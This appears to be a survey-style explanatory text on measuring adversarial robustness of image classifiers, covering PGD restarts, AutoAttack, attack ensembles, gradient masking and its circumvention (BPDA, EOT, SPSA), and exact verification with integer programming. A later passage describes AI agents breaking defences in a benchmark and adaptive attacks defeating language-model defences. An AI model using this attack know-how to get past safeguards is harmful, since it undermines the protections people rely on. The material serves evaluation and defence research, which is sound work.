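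Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The final losses for each image lay close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much higher losses than PGD, but acknowledged that isolated, much higher peaks could exist. If one start in 100,000 leads to such a peak, there is a 37% chance that 100,000 starts all miss it.

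Restarts can also weaken an attack by using up its computing time. Cinà and colleagues limited each attack to 2,000 passes through the network. One software library ran Auto-PGD with five starts instead of one, and under one measure of change it scored 26% instead of 91% on their quality scale. The extra starts had used up the passes before the attack could look for smaller changes.

Targeting a different wrong class in each run can work better than restarting at random. In an example from Gowal and colleagues, a linear classifier has three classes and a single input feature. Moving right raises the score of one wrong class, but never enough to overtake the correct class within the budget. Moving left allows the other wrong class to overtake it. The margin loss uses the higher-scoring wrong class, so its graph is a V, and a search from a random start goes the wrong way half the time. Two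 random restarts therefore succeed 75% of the time. Two runs that each target a different wrong class always succeed, because the difference between two scores is linear and has no second peak.

Targeting each wrong class in a separate run applies the exact method for linear classifiers with several classes to PGD. Gowal and colleagues prove that this always finds the worst case for a linear model if the allowed set is convex and every wrong class gets a run. They also tested ordinary PGD with two restarts on a million random three-class linear classifiers, and it found a damaging change in 96% of the cases where one existed. Neither method is guaranteed to find the worst case for deeper networks, and they could construct examples that favour either one. Croce and Hein found that targeting nine wrong classes beat five untargeted restarts in 35 of 36 comparisons on colour-image datasets, by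 as much as 12 points. On MNIST the untargeted version usually did better.

### Searching without gradients

A gradient-free attack uses only the network's outputs. Square Attack, for example, tries random changes to the input and keeps those that bring the classifier closer to an error. Without the information in the gradient, it should normally do worse than a gradient attack, and on most CIFAR-10 models it does. If it does better, Carlini and colleagues take that as strong evidence of gradient masking.

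They also suggest a cruder test of trying a few hundred thousand random changes on about a hundred inputs. If any succeed where the gradient attack failed, the gradient attack needs improving.

### Keeping the best result for each input

Every attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case impact for each input. The largest of several lower bounds is still a lower bound, and is at least as tight as the others. An extra attack may waste computing time, but it can't loosen the bound. The attacker has to take the largest impact for each input before averaging, because two attacks with the same average may succeed on different images.

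Croce and Hein's results show the benefit. The table gives the share of test images that each attack made the classifier get wrong, for defences by Mądry and colleagues, Wang and Zhang, and Xiao and colleagues. The FAB attack, introduced in *Minimally Distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification.

| Defence | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four combined |
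|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 55.3% | 55.7% | 55.3% | 46.9% | 56.0% |
| Wang and Zhang, CIFAR-10 | 30.4% | 70.3% | 70.9% | 33.2% | 73.1% |
| Xiao, CIFAR-10 | 60.0% | 67.7% | 20.7% | 79.6% | 81.5% |
| Mądry, MNIST | 9.4% | 9.4% | 6.3% | 11.4% | 11.5% |

FAB was the best single attack on Wang and Zhang's model, but there were 217 test images, out of 10,000, on which it failed and at least one other attack succeeded. On Xiao's model, Square Attack did best, and FAB caused no errors beyond those the classifier already made.

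The rule assumes that the classifier always gives the same answer to the same input. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) describes a randomised defence that can also refuse to answer. If someone submits the same unaltered image often enough, the defence will eventually reject it, so counting any single failure would overstate the damage. For random classifiers, Croce and Hein averaged each attack's results over five runs before choosing the better attack.

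### AutoAttack

The four attacks in the table make up AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein released in 2020. The cross-entropy version of Auto-PGD runs once, for 100 steps. The DLR version and FAB each target the nine wrong classes with the highest scores, with 100 steps per run. Square Attack gets 5,000 queries. The settings are the same for every model.

At the time, each group that proposed a defence chose and tuned its own attacks, and many chose badly. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. For 48 of them, the accuracy under attack was lower than the original paper had reported, by more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8. For the remaining model, it was 0.03 points higher than in the original evaluation, which had used 180 restarts.

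AutoAttack became the standard partly because it needed no tuning and took about as much computation as the evaluations researchers already ran. *RobustBench* (2020) made it the basis of a public leaderboard, so everyone used the same test. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls RobustBench the most widely used benchmark of its kind, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as its standard tool.

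Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test, not as the strongest possible attack. Accordingly, the leaderboard lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack beside the best known accuracy, which may come from another attack, as *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes. Some researchers also shorten the test. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB and used less computation, and its accuracies were about half a point above the leaderboard's.

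### Scoring an attack against a pool

AutoAttack reports accuracy at one budget, ε. If an attack instead searches for the smallest change to each input that causes an error, the sizes it finds can be sorted to give a curve of accuracy against ε. A stronger attack lowers the curve and the area under it.

Cinà and colleagues used these areas to score more than 100 attack implementations. For each image, they took the smallest damaging change that any attack in the pool had found, and drew a curve from those. An attack's optimality on a model is

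optimality = (A₀ − A_attack) / (A₀ − A_pool)

A_attack and A_pool are the areas under the two curves, up to the budget at which the pool's curve reaches zero. A₀ is what the area would be if the attack never succeeded, which is that budget times the accuracy on unaltered images. A score of 100% means the attack matched the best of the pool on every image, and 0% means it found no adversarial examples within that budget.

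No attack averaged 100% across the models. On CIFAR-10 with a per-pixel budget, the best attack scored 97.6% and the one-step gradient attack scored 62.9%. On ImageNet, two implementations of Auto-PGD scored 39% and 97%. Cinà and colleagues noticed that the one scoring 39% used the cross-entropy loss, while the other used the DLR loss.

The score compares an attack only with other attacks, not with the true worst case. The invented test set of ten images shows the difference, because its true minimums are known. Suppose a pool of attacks improves on the original attack for four images, lowering the change needed from 11 to 9 levels for image 5, from 10 to 8 for image 6, from 14 to 13 for image 8 and from 26 to 24 for image 10. The pool's curve reaches zero at 24 levels, so A₀ is 0.9 × 24 = 21.6. The area is 9.5 for the attack and 9.0 for the pool, which gives an optimality of 12.1/12.6, or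 96%. If we replace the pool's results with the true minimums, the same attack scores 88%, but for a real network we wouldn't know those minimums and could calculate only the 96%.

### Building a better ensemble

In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) used this score to decide which attacks to combine. They collected 30 defences, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, and tested each on 1,000 images. They built their ensembles on 17 of the defences and kept the other 13 for testing. Their pool contained several attacks that look for the smallest damaging change, including a new version of Auto-PGD. They used random restarts and runs aimed at wrong classes where the attack method allowed them.

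The ensemble starts empty. At each step, the procedure gives more queries (forward or backward passes through the network) to whichever attack would raise average optimality most per added query. Scionis and colleagues recorded the ensembles at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Average optimality on the 13 held-out defences stayed within 0.4 percentage points of the average on the other 17, so the chosen attacks worked about as well on new models.

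They compared the ensembles with AutoAttack in two ways. One used optimality over the whole curve, with AutoAttack's curve estimated from its results at ten budgets. The other used accuracy at the standard budget, where people normally run AutoAttack. The table shows the number of held-out defences, out of 13, on which the ensemble did at least as well as AutoAttack.

| Size of a change | Queries | Whole curve | Standard budget |
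|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute changes (ℓ₁) | 4,000 | 8 | 2 |
| | 8,000 | 12 | 7 |
| | 12,000 | 13 | 10 |
| Straight-line distance (ℓ₂) | 4,000 | 12 | 13 |
| | 8,000 | 12 | 13 |
| | 12,000 | 12 | 13 |
| Largest change to any value (ℓ∞) | 4,000 | 9 | 4 |
| | 8,000 | 10 | 5 |
| | 12,000 | 10 | 5 |

The ensemble's clearest improvement over AutoAttack is under ℓ₂. At 12,000 queries and the standard budget, it reduced classifiers' accuracy by 1.5 points more than AutoAttack on average. One ImageNet model's accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the ensemble, so AutoAttack overestimated its worst-case accuracy by at least 4.8 points. Under ℓ₁, the ensemble's average advantage was 0.6 points. Under ℓ∞, the per-pixel budget that most papers use, AutoAttack was ahead by 0.2 points.

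The comparison with AutoAttack is uneven because the largest ensemble was allowed more queries. AutoAttack used at most about 7,000 per image on these defences, and far fewer on weak ones. But under ℓ₂, the 4,000-query ensemble did at least as well as AutoAttack on all 13 defences at the standard budget. Scionis and colleagues also built ensembles for ℓ₀, which counts how many values change and which AutoAttack doesn't cover. At 12,000 queries, these scored between 98.1% and 99.8% on the held-out defences.

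Those scores are again relative to the pool, which contains only attacks that use the network's gradients. Scionis and colleagues say that the pool does not faithfully test defences with gradient masking. All the attacks in the pool could miss the same damaging changes, and the ensemble would still score close to 100%.

The curves also show how much a ranking depends on ε. When Scionis and colleagues ranked the defences by AutoAttack at a range of budgets, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places under ℓ₂, and all 10 ImageNet models moved by at least two under ℓ∞. Two of the CIFAR-10 models had 71.1% and 58.9% accuracy under AutoAttack at the standard ℓ₂ budget, but the second was more accurate at larger budgets. Scionis and colleagues therefore also rank defences by the area under the whole curve, which avoids choosing one ε but gives weight to budgets that may not matter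 for a particular use.

### Convergence checks

Carlini and colleagues describe several ways to catch a search that has stopped too soon or isn't working. The attacker can plot the loss or success rate against the number of steps and check that the curve levels off. Adding restarts should eventually stop producing new successes. Success should rise with the budget and reach 100% when the budget is very large. With a per-pixel budget of half the brightness range, the attacker can turn any image into the same plain grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing, and an attack that leaves accuracy above that level has a fault.

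Papers often treat passing these checks as a sign that there is no gradient masking. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* found little change between 100 and 1,000 steps, or with more restarts, and drew this conclusion from the restart result. *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes* (2020) drew it from an accuracy of zero at large budgets. These results rule out some faults, but a search can pass every check and still miss a damaging change.

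In the V-shaped example, suppose the classifier errs when L(x) is above 2. With a budget of 1, PGD from x = 0 stops at the lower peak, where the loss is 1. Doubling the number of steps doesn't change this, and ten random restarts can all end there too. With a budget of 3, PGD reaches x = 3 and succeeds, so the attack also passes the large-budget check. An attacker who runs PGD from 0 at every budget would estimate the minimum distortion as 2, but the true value is 0.89, on the other side of the V.

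We may also learn little about one budget from a check at another. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded the path of PGD on two networks trained to resist attacks on small images of clothing, one at a budget of 0.1 and the other at 0.2. In runs at 0.1, the loss levelled off for both networks, their average final losses differed by only 0.052, and their accuracies were 73% and 75%. At 0.2, the first network kept 8% accuracy and the second 68%. Durgule concludes that loss curves don't reliably distinguish strong networks from weak ones. I think that goes further than the data, because the curves came from runs at 0.1, where the two networks were about equally accurate, though the curves didn't predict the 60-point difference at 0.2.

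## Recognising a search that failed

A search that stops at a lower peak usually does some damage, but other failed searches do almost none, even on a model that a better attack would reduce to 0% accuracy. The most common reason is gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are useless to an attacker although damaging changes to the input still exist. Some defences mask gradients by design, and some models develop masking unintentionally during training. Most attacks follow the gradient, so these attacks fail against a masked model and it looks robust.

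### A gradient that rounds to zero

Suppose a linear classifier sorts 1,000-pixel images into two classes, and changing any pixel by one brightness level changes the margin by 0.05. An image has a margin of 200, and the attacker can change each pixel by up to 8 levels. The attacker can then lower the margin by 1,000 × 0.05 × 8 = 400, to −200, so the image is easy to misclassify.

PGD with the cross-entropy loss doesn't find this change. The gradient for each pixel is about 0.05 × e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁸. The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can hold is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the gradient rounds to zero and PGD never changes the image. Random starts don't help, because a random change within the budget typically shifts the margin by about 7, and the gradient stays at zero until the margin is down to about 100. The success rate will be 0% however many steps and restarts the attacker uses.

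With the margin loss, the gradient is 0.05 per pixel however large the margin is. Steps of 2 levels take the margin from 200 to 100, then 0, then −100, so the classifier errs after three steps. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so the gradient's size matters only when it rounds to zero. At a margin of 50, the cross-entropy gradient would be about 10⁻²³, and PGD would still take full-sized steps.

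Defensive distillation appeared to work because of this effect. Papernot and colleagues trained a network with all its scores divided by 100, then removed the division when classifying new images. In their evaluation, the attack's success rate fell from 91% on a network trained without the division to 0.5% on one trained with it. A network trained this way learns to produce much larger scores to compensate. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the absolute scores for an MNIST image added up to 5.8 on average for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one. A follow-up, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), found that the gradient was almost always zero in 32-bit arithmetic. An attack that computed its loss from the scores succeeded on every image, under three measures of the size of a change.

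The follow-up calls the protection from distillation marginal. On MNIST, the average straight-line distance needed to reach a randomly chosen wrong class rose from 1.76 to 2.2, but the increase on CIFAR-10, from 0.33 to 0.60, is not so small. All four figures are upper bounds on the minimum distortion, so they don't show how much the minimum itself rose.

Using the scores doesn't always fix an attack. Carlini and Wagner examined an attack that changes two pixels at a time, choosing pixels that raise the target class's score and lower the others. It already used the scores, but when a class with no chance of being predicted moved from −100 to −90, it gave that change as much weight as an equal change in a class close to the top. Distillation magnified these irrelevant differences, and the attack succeeded on only 0.45% of images. Carlini and Wagner divided the scores by 100, switched to the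 resulting probabilities and made two smaller changes. Success rose to 96.4%, with 4.7% of the pixels changed on average. The modified attack succeeded on 86% of images against an undefended network, so distillation had made the network no safer.

### Rounding, randomness and long computations

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found several other ways published defences masked their gradients. One is to process the input, before it reaches the classifier, with a step that has no useful derivative. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel to the nearest multiple of 16. A pixel at brightness 100 becomes 96, and so does a pixel at 99 or 101, so the gradient is zero. But an attacker with a budget of 8 levels can raise the pixel to 105, which the defence rounds to 112.

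Athalye and colleagues run the image through the rounding step as usual, but compute the gradient as if that step passed its input through unchanged. This gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps, but it usually succeeds. They call the method backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The attacker still has to keep the rounding in place when computing the classifier's answer. When Athalye and colleagues replaced such a step there too, the attack became many times weaker or failed altogether.

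Uesato and colleagues instead used SPSA, an attack that avoids gradients. It nudges every pixel up or down at random, measures the loss, then measures it again with all the nudges reversed. The difference gives an estimate of the slope, and the attack averages many such estimates. With nudges of 8 levels, a pixel at 100 goes to 108 and 92, which the defence rounds to 112 and 96. The rounded value moves by 16 levels when the pixel moves by 16, so the estimated slope of the rounding step is 1, the same value BPDA assumes. SPSA needs more computing time, because gradient-free searches are orders of magnitude less efficient than gradient attacks.

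Randomness masks gradients differently. Xie and colleagues randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it, so a gradient computed for one resizing may point the wrong way for the next. Suppose a pixel's average gradient is 1 and the randomness adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 5. A single gradient then has the right sign 58% of the time, and the average of 25 gradients does 84% of the time. Because PGD uses only the gradient's sign, averaging makes the pixel's net movement in the right direction more than four times as fast.

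This averaging is called expectation over transformation (EOT). Xie and colleagues had tried an attack on 21 fixed resizing patterns and dismissed an attack on many more as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues used EOT to reduce accuracy to 0%, even when they counted an image as misclassified only if the classifier got it wrong all ten times.

A very long computation can make a gradient too small or too large to use. If each stage halves the gradient, 150 stages take it from 1 to below the smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can hold. If each stage doubles it, 128 stages take it above the largest. PixelDefend, a defence by Song and colleagues, has this problem. It adjusts an image pixel by pixel towards images to which a generative model assigns a high probability, before classifying it. An attacker who differentiates through the whole procedure gets no useful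 gradient. Athalye and colleagues again used BPDA, treating the cleaning procedure as if it left the image unchanged, and Uesato and colleagues used SPSA.

An attacker can also avoid differentiating through the cleaning procedure by searching only among images that it should leave unchanged. Athalye and colleagues tried this on Defense-GAN, a similar defence for MNIST. The attack would have defeated a perfect cleaning procedure, but the real one alters even these images, which spoils the attack. BPDA succeeded on 45% of images, leaving 55% accuracy.

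### Published defences under stronger attacks

Athalye and colleagues examined nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, that claimed robustness without proof against an attacker who knows the model's weights. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partly. In the same year, Uesato and colleagues tested five defences, including some of the same ones. The table compares accuracy under the original kind of attack with accuracy under the stronger one.

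| Defence | Images | Original attack | Stronger attack | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Image transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet | 15% | 0% | Uesato and colleagues |
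| Random resizing | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Random resizing | ImageNet | 36% | about 1% | Uesato and colleagues |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 75% | 10% | Uesato and colleagues |
| Neural-network denoiser | ImageNet | 75% | 0% | Uesato and colleagues |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 16% | 15% | Athalye and colleagues |

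The two starting figures for PixelDefend differ because Uesato and colleagues measured theirs on a faster version of the defence, using a one-step attack built against the undefended network. After the stronger attacks, the two groups' figures are almost the same.

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.69 both become 1111110000, so small changes within a level have no effect on the network. Its inventors combined it with adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, and reported 80% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, well below the 47% they measured for Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training without encoding. The encoded network had been trained against a weak attack and had learned to resist only that attack.

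Adversarial training kept most of its reported robustness when tested with other attacks. Uesato and colleagues didn't expect it to mask gradients, but they checked by running SPSA on a network trained this way. The network was 51% accurate under SPSA and 47% under PGD, and only 0.2% of images withstood PGD but not SPSA. Croce and Hein's four combined attacks later reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 defence to 44%, so 47% was also an overestimate, but a small one. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still counts adversarial training among the defences that survive serious testing, but notes that it scales poorly to large models, protects only against the kind of change used in training, and lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

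All of these stronger attacks needed someone to study the defence and work out why the standard attack had failed. An attacker designs an adaptive attack after the defence is complete, using full knowledge of how it works. The change to the attack can be small, as it was for a detector that Uesato and colleagues tested. The detector flagged any image to which a generative model assigned a low probability, and caught 99.7% of ordinary PGD images while wrongly flagging 1% of unaltered ones. Uesato and colleagues added the image's probability under that model to the attack's objective, so that PGD looked for images that were both misclassified and probable. The detector caught none of the images this attack produced.

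*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* recounts that Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences published between 2018 and 2020 and broke all of them. Many of the original evaluations had included an adaptive attack, but the defenders had stopped before finding one that worked.

The figures of seven out of nine and thirteen out of thirteen describe only the work each study examined, and shouldn't be read as the share of all defences that fail. Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen to teach attack methods. Uesato and colleagues chose four defences because they expected them to fail, and adversarial training because they did not expect it to fail. The nine papers in Athalye and colleagues' study come closest to a complete set, but they cover one conference in one year, and one of them proposed a way of studying adversarial images rather than a defence. Attack researchers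 also have little reason to publish a failed attack. Croce and Hein's results were milder, with 13 of 49 models losing more than 10 points, although their attacks were not adaptive.

### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masking. In each, an attack either does worse than another that should be no stronger, or fails when it should be certain to succeed.

| Result | Why it points to a failed search |
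|---|---|
| One gradient step succeeds more often than many | An attack with many steps can correct its direction, so it has probably got stuck |
| Black-box attacks, which don't use the weights, beat white-box attacks, which do | An attacker who has the weights can ignore them and run the black-box attack |
| Random changes succeed where the gradient attack fails | Damaging changes exist nearby and the gradient didn't lead to them |
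| A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate | Every change allowed under the smaller budget is still allowed |
| An unlimited budget doesn't give 100% success | The attacker could replace the whole image |

Some defence papers report a weaker attacker doing more damage than a stronger one. *Thermometer Encoding* reported 80% accuracy under a white-box attack but only 67% on adversarial images built against a different network. The second attack used less information about the model, yet it caused more errors, so the white-box search had missed some and the true robust accuracy could not be 80%. Similarly, Square Attack, which uses no gradients, beat every gradient attack in AutoAttack on Xiao and colleagues' defence. Gradient masking can also mislead methods that never run an attack, such as CLEVER, which estimates the minimum distortion from gradients around the input.

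A defender who sees none of the five signs may still have a masked model. Athalye and colleagues said that the list might not cover every case, but researchers began to use it as a pass-or-fail test for defences. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cites eight papers that did so and gives a counterexample, parametric noise injection. This defence adds random noise to a network's weights, and its inventors had reported none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues adversarially trained ResNet-50, a common image network, on 100 ImageNet classes with and without the noise. They then attacked both versions with ten steps of PGD and five restarts.

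| Budget | Without noise, PGD | With noise, PGD | With noise, PGD and EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 65.4% | 70.3% | 62.7% |
| 4/255 | 50.9% | 60.6% | 44.5% |

Under ordinary PGD, the noise seems to add five to ten points of accuracy. When the attacker averages 25 gradients at each step (EOT), the noisy network does worse than the plain one at both budgets. The same pattern appeared on a different type of network, a transformer, where the noise raised accuracy from 42.3% to 44.8% under PGD, but accuracy with the noise fell to 40.6% under EOT.

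The five signs don't appear here because they mostly detect attacks that don't work at all, and the noise weakens the gradient without making it useless. At the smaller budget, one gradient step left the noisy network with 77.6% accuracy and ten steps left it with 70.3%, so more steps did more damage, as they should. EOT used 25 times as many gradients, and ordinary PGD might have closed part of the difference with 250 steps. The defence would still fail, because the damaging changes exist whichever search finds them. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding EOT to the checklist, but warn that a model could pass the longer list and still be masked.

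### Harm that nobody can find

A defender could object, with some justification, that a damaging change nobody can find does no harm. The denoiser that fell to 0% accuracy had won a competition against more than 100 attacks whose designers had no access to the model and didn't know which defence it used. A company that keeps its weights secret may mostly face attackers like these. Some of the image transformations that Athalye and colleagues broke may also be stronger against an attacker who doesn't know exactly how they work.

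Attack methods improve while a deployed model stays the same. Defensive distillation appeared at a security conference in 2016, and Carlini and Wagner broke it the same year. Athalye and colleagues released their attacks in February 2018, before the conference where the defenders were due to present their work. Once someone publishes a better attack, anyone can run it on every deployed copy of the model.

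Making the search slower doesn't help much either. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence is no more robust if an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. A proof that the search would take centuries would matter, but none of the broken defences came with one, and their inventors had usually shown only that their own attack failed.

Masking also makes it harder for defenders to find their own model's failures. Uesato and colleagues point out that a developer who can't find these failures can't know before deployment whether the model might fail catastrophically. Adversarial training needs a fast, effective attack at every step, and gradient-free searches are far too slow. Uesato and colleagues therefore recommend building models that are easy to test thoroughly with attacks, so that a good score is evidence of robustness. A defender who relies on attackers' ignorance can still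 make the narrower claim that attackers with a stated amount of knowledge and computing time failed, but this is not a claim about robust accuracy.

### AI agents as attackers

Writing an adaptive attack used to require an expert. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether AI agents could do it. They collected 51 implementations of image defences from research code and added 24 from an online course that had rewritten published defences to be easy to analyse. The agent received the defence's code and 1,000 images, and had to return altered images within the budget. A defence counted as broken if its accuracy on the altered images was less than half its accuracy on the originals.

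In the first version of *AutoAdvExBench*, from March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on research code, breaking 11 of the 51 defences (21%). An older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did best on the course exercises, breaking 18 of 24. Attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. The version published that July (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reports higher scores. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the research defences and 79% of the exercises, and the best combination of agents broke 37% and 87%.

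The defences that an agent didn't break are not necessarily robust. The first version records how far Claude 3.7 Sonnet got with each of the 51 research defences:

| Stage | Defences that reached it |
|---|---|
| Run the defence as a function from images to scores | 31 |
| Make that function differentiable | 22 |
| Carry out a one-step gradient attack | 13 |
| Break the defence with PGD | 11 |

Half of the 40 failures came before the agent had the defence running in a usable form. None of the agents broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because they kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version. Masking caused some of the later failures. When the gradient existed but didn't help the attack, the agents never found the right fix, and one agent wrote its own gradient, which returned the sum of the pixel values.

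Coding agents have improved a lot since mid-2025, so 37% probably understates what they can do now. Agents have also begun to invent search methods. In *Claudini* (2026), agents with access to a library of existing attacks on language models devised algorithms that outperformed more than 30 earlier ones. They did much worse without the library.

Language-model defences have the same weakness as image defences. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten of them. Five stopped almost all of a fixed set of attacks, but four of those five let more attacks through once the attacker adapted to them.

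## How large the gap is where the exact answer is known

A complete verifier can often compute a small network's worst case exactly, which lets researchers compare an attack's result with the true answer. The problem is NP-complete and some cases take too long to solve, so these comparisons cover only the networks and images on which the verifier finished.

### Turning a network into linear constraints

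Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, wrote the search for a damaging change as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The weighted sums in a network are already linear, so only the ReLUs need special treatment. Call a ReLU's input z and its output h, and suppose that z stays between l and u for every allowed image, with l negative and u positive. Tjeng and colleagues add a variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

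```
h ≥ 0
h ≥ z
h ≤ u·a
h ≤ z − l(1 − a)
```

If a = 0, the constraints h ≥ 0 and h ≤ u·a force h = 0, and h ≥ z then requires z ≤ 0. If a = 1, h ≥ z and h ≤ z − l(1 − a) force h = z, and h ≥ 0 then requires z ≥ 0. In both cases, h = max(0, z).

The V-shaped loss L(x) = x + 10·ReLU(−x − 0.6) needs one such variable, a. With a budget of 1 around x = 0, the neuron's input lies between −1.6 and 0.4. Setting a = 0 restricts x to between −0.6 and 1, where the largest loss is 1. Setting a = 1 restricts x to between −1 and −0.6, where the largest loss is 3. Both problems are linear, so the solver can easily solve them exactly and prove that the maximum is 3, whereas PGD from x = 0 stops at a loss of 1.

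With n such variables there are 2ⁿ combinations, but a solver can usually skip most of them. It starts by letting every a take any value between 0 and 1. This gives a linear program whose answer is at least as bad as the true worst case, so if that answer is harmless, the image is safe. Otherwise the solver picks one variable, fixes it at 0 and then at 1, and repeats the test for each value. This is called branch and bound.

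A ReLU that can't switch on or off within the budget needs no variable. On one of Tjeng and colleagues' MNIST networks, only about 121 of the 4,804 ReLUs could switch at a budget of 0.1, and more than 95% of images needed no branching. The solver can also find the minimum distortion by treating the budget as a variable to minimise.

### How far attacks overshoot the minimum distortion

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and colleagues compared the changes an attack found with the smallest changes that would fool a small network. The network had three layers of 24 neurons and classified 97% of MNIST digits correctly. For each of ten images, they searched for the smallest change that would make the network classify it as each of the nine other digits, 90 searches in all. Each search started from the change found by Carlini and Wagner's score-based attack. They then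 used the verifier Reluplex to test whether a smaller change would work, and narrowed the range until they knew the minimum to within 0.001. They repeated the searches on an adversarially trained copy of the network.

| Network | Searches solved | Attack's average distortion | Average minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| Adversarial training | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 |

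These figures measure distance as the largest change to any pixel and cover only the solved searches. On both networks, the change the attack found was on average about 12% larger than the minimum.

Reluplex ran out of time on 52 of the 90 searches for the ordinary network, and these were probably not typical. The attack's average distortion was 0.063 over all 90, so it must have been about 0.078 on the unsolved searches, nearly twice as large as on the solved ones. Carlini and colleagues report an average improvement of only 6% over all 90, but for each unsolved search they used the smallest change found before time ran out, which is only another upper bound. The 6% is therefore lower than the average for the solved searches partly because the verifier didn't finish, and it isn't evidence that the attack did better on the unsolved ones.

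In many cases, the gap was larger than the average suggests. The true minimum was 30% or 40% below the attack's result, so the attack had changed the image roughly one and a half times as much as necessary. Gradient descent had started in the wrong direction and settled in a poor local minimum. Moving the starting point a small step from the original image towards the true minimum was enough for gradient descent to reach it, but random steps hardly helped.

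If the attack did badly on an image for one target digit, it often did badly on that image for others too. For one image of a 9, the minimum was 21% to 47% lower than the attack's result. Trying more target classes therefore helps an attacker less than the number of runs suggests.

Marro and Lombardi made a larger comparison, using about 2,250 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained 18 networks with about 2,000 to 80,000 weights and used Tjeng and colleagues' program to find the exact minimum distortions. The table shows how far each search's average distortion exceeded the average minimum.

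| Search | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 414% | 1,207% |
| One gradient step | 44% | 32% |
| PGD | 11% | 19% |
| DeepFool | 22% | 6% |
| Best of seven attacks for each image | 4.1% | 2.2% |

DeepFool repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps towards the nearest class boundary. It did better than PGD on CIFAR-10 and worse on MNIST, so combining attacks helped on both. A pool of attacks with far fewer steps each overshot the exact answer by 4.7% and 2.0%, so more computing time made little difference.

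Adversarial training made the pool less accurate on all six architectures. Its average overshoot ranged from 1.4% to 4.5% on ordinary networks and from 2.5% to 8.8% on adversarially trained ones. These averages exclude the images for which the solver couldn't establish the minimum, about 12% for MNIST and 16% for CIFAR-10. On one CIFAR-10 architecture, the solver established the minimum for fewer than 60% of the images under either ordinary or adversarial training.

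The overshoot was so regular that a straight line fitted to the pool's distances explained more than 99% of the variation in the true distances. Marro and Lombardi suggest using such a line to correct an attack's result, but fitting it requires exact answers. They also caution that their results may not hold for other data or defended models.

### How many errors PGD missed at a fixed budget

A small overshoot in distance can still cause a large error in robust accuracy. If an attack always overshoots by 4%, then at a budget of 0.1 it misses only the images whose minimum distortion lies between about 0.096 and 0.1. The size of the error depends on how many images fall in that range, which could be very few or a great many.

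Tjeng and colleagues counted these misses directly. They used one convolutional architecture, trained separately to resist changes of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on MNIST, and determined whether each of the 10,000 test images had an adversarial example at each budget. The last column of the table leaves out images the network gets wrong without any attack, since finding those takes no search.

| Budget | Ordinary test error | Error under PGD | Exact worst-case error | Share of the added error that PGD found |
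|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 89% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 82% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 79% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 57% |

PGD missed 27 vulnerable images at the smallest budget and 976 at the largest, where the PGD estimate of robust accuracy was 61% and the true figure was 51%.

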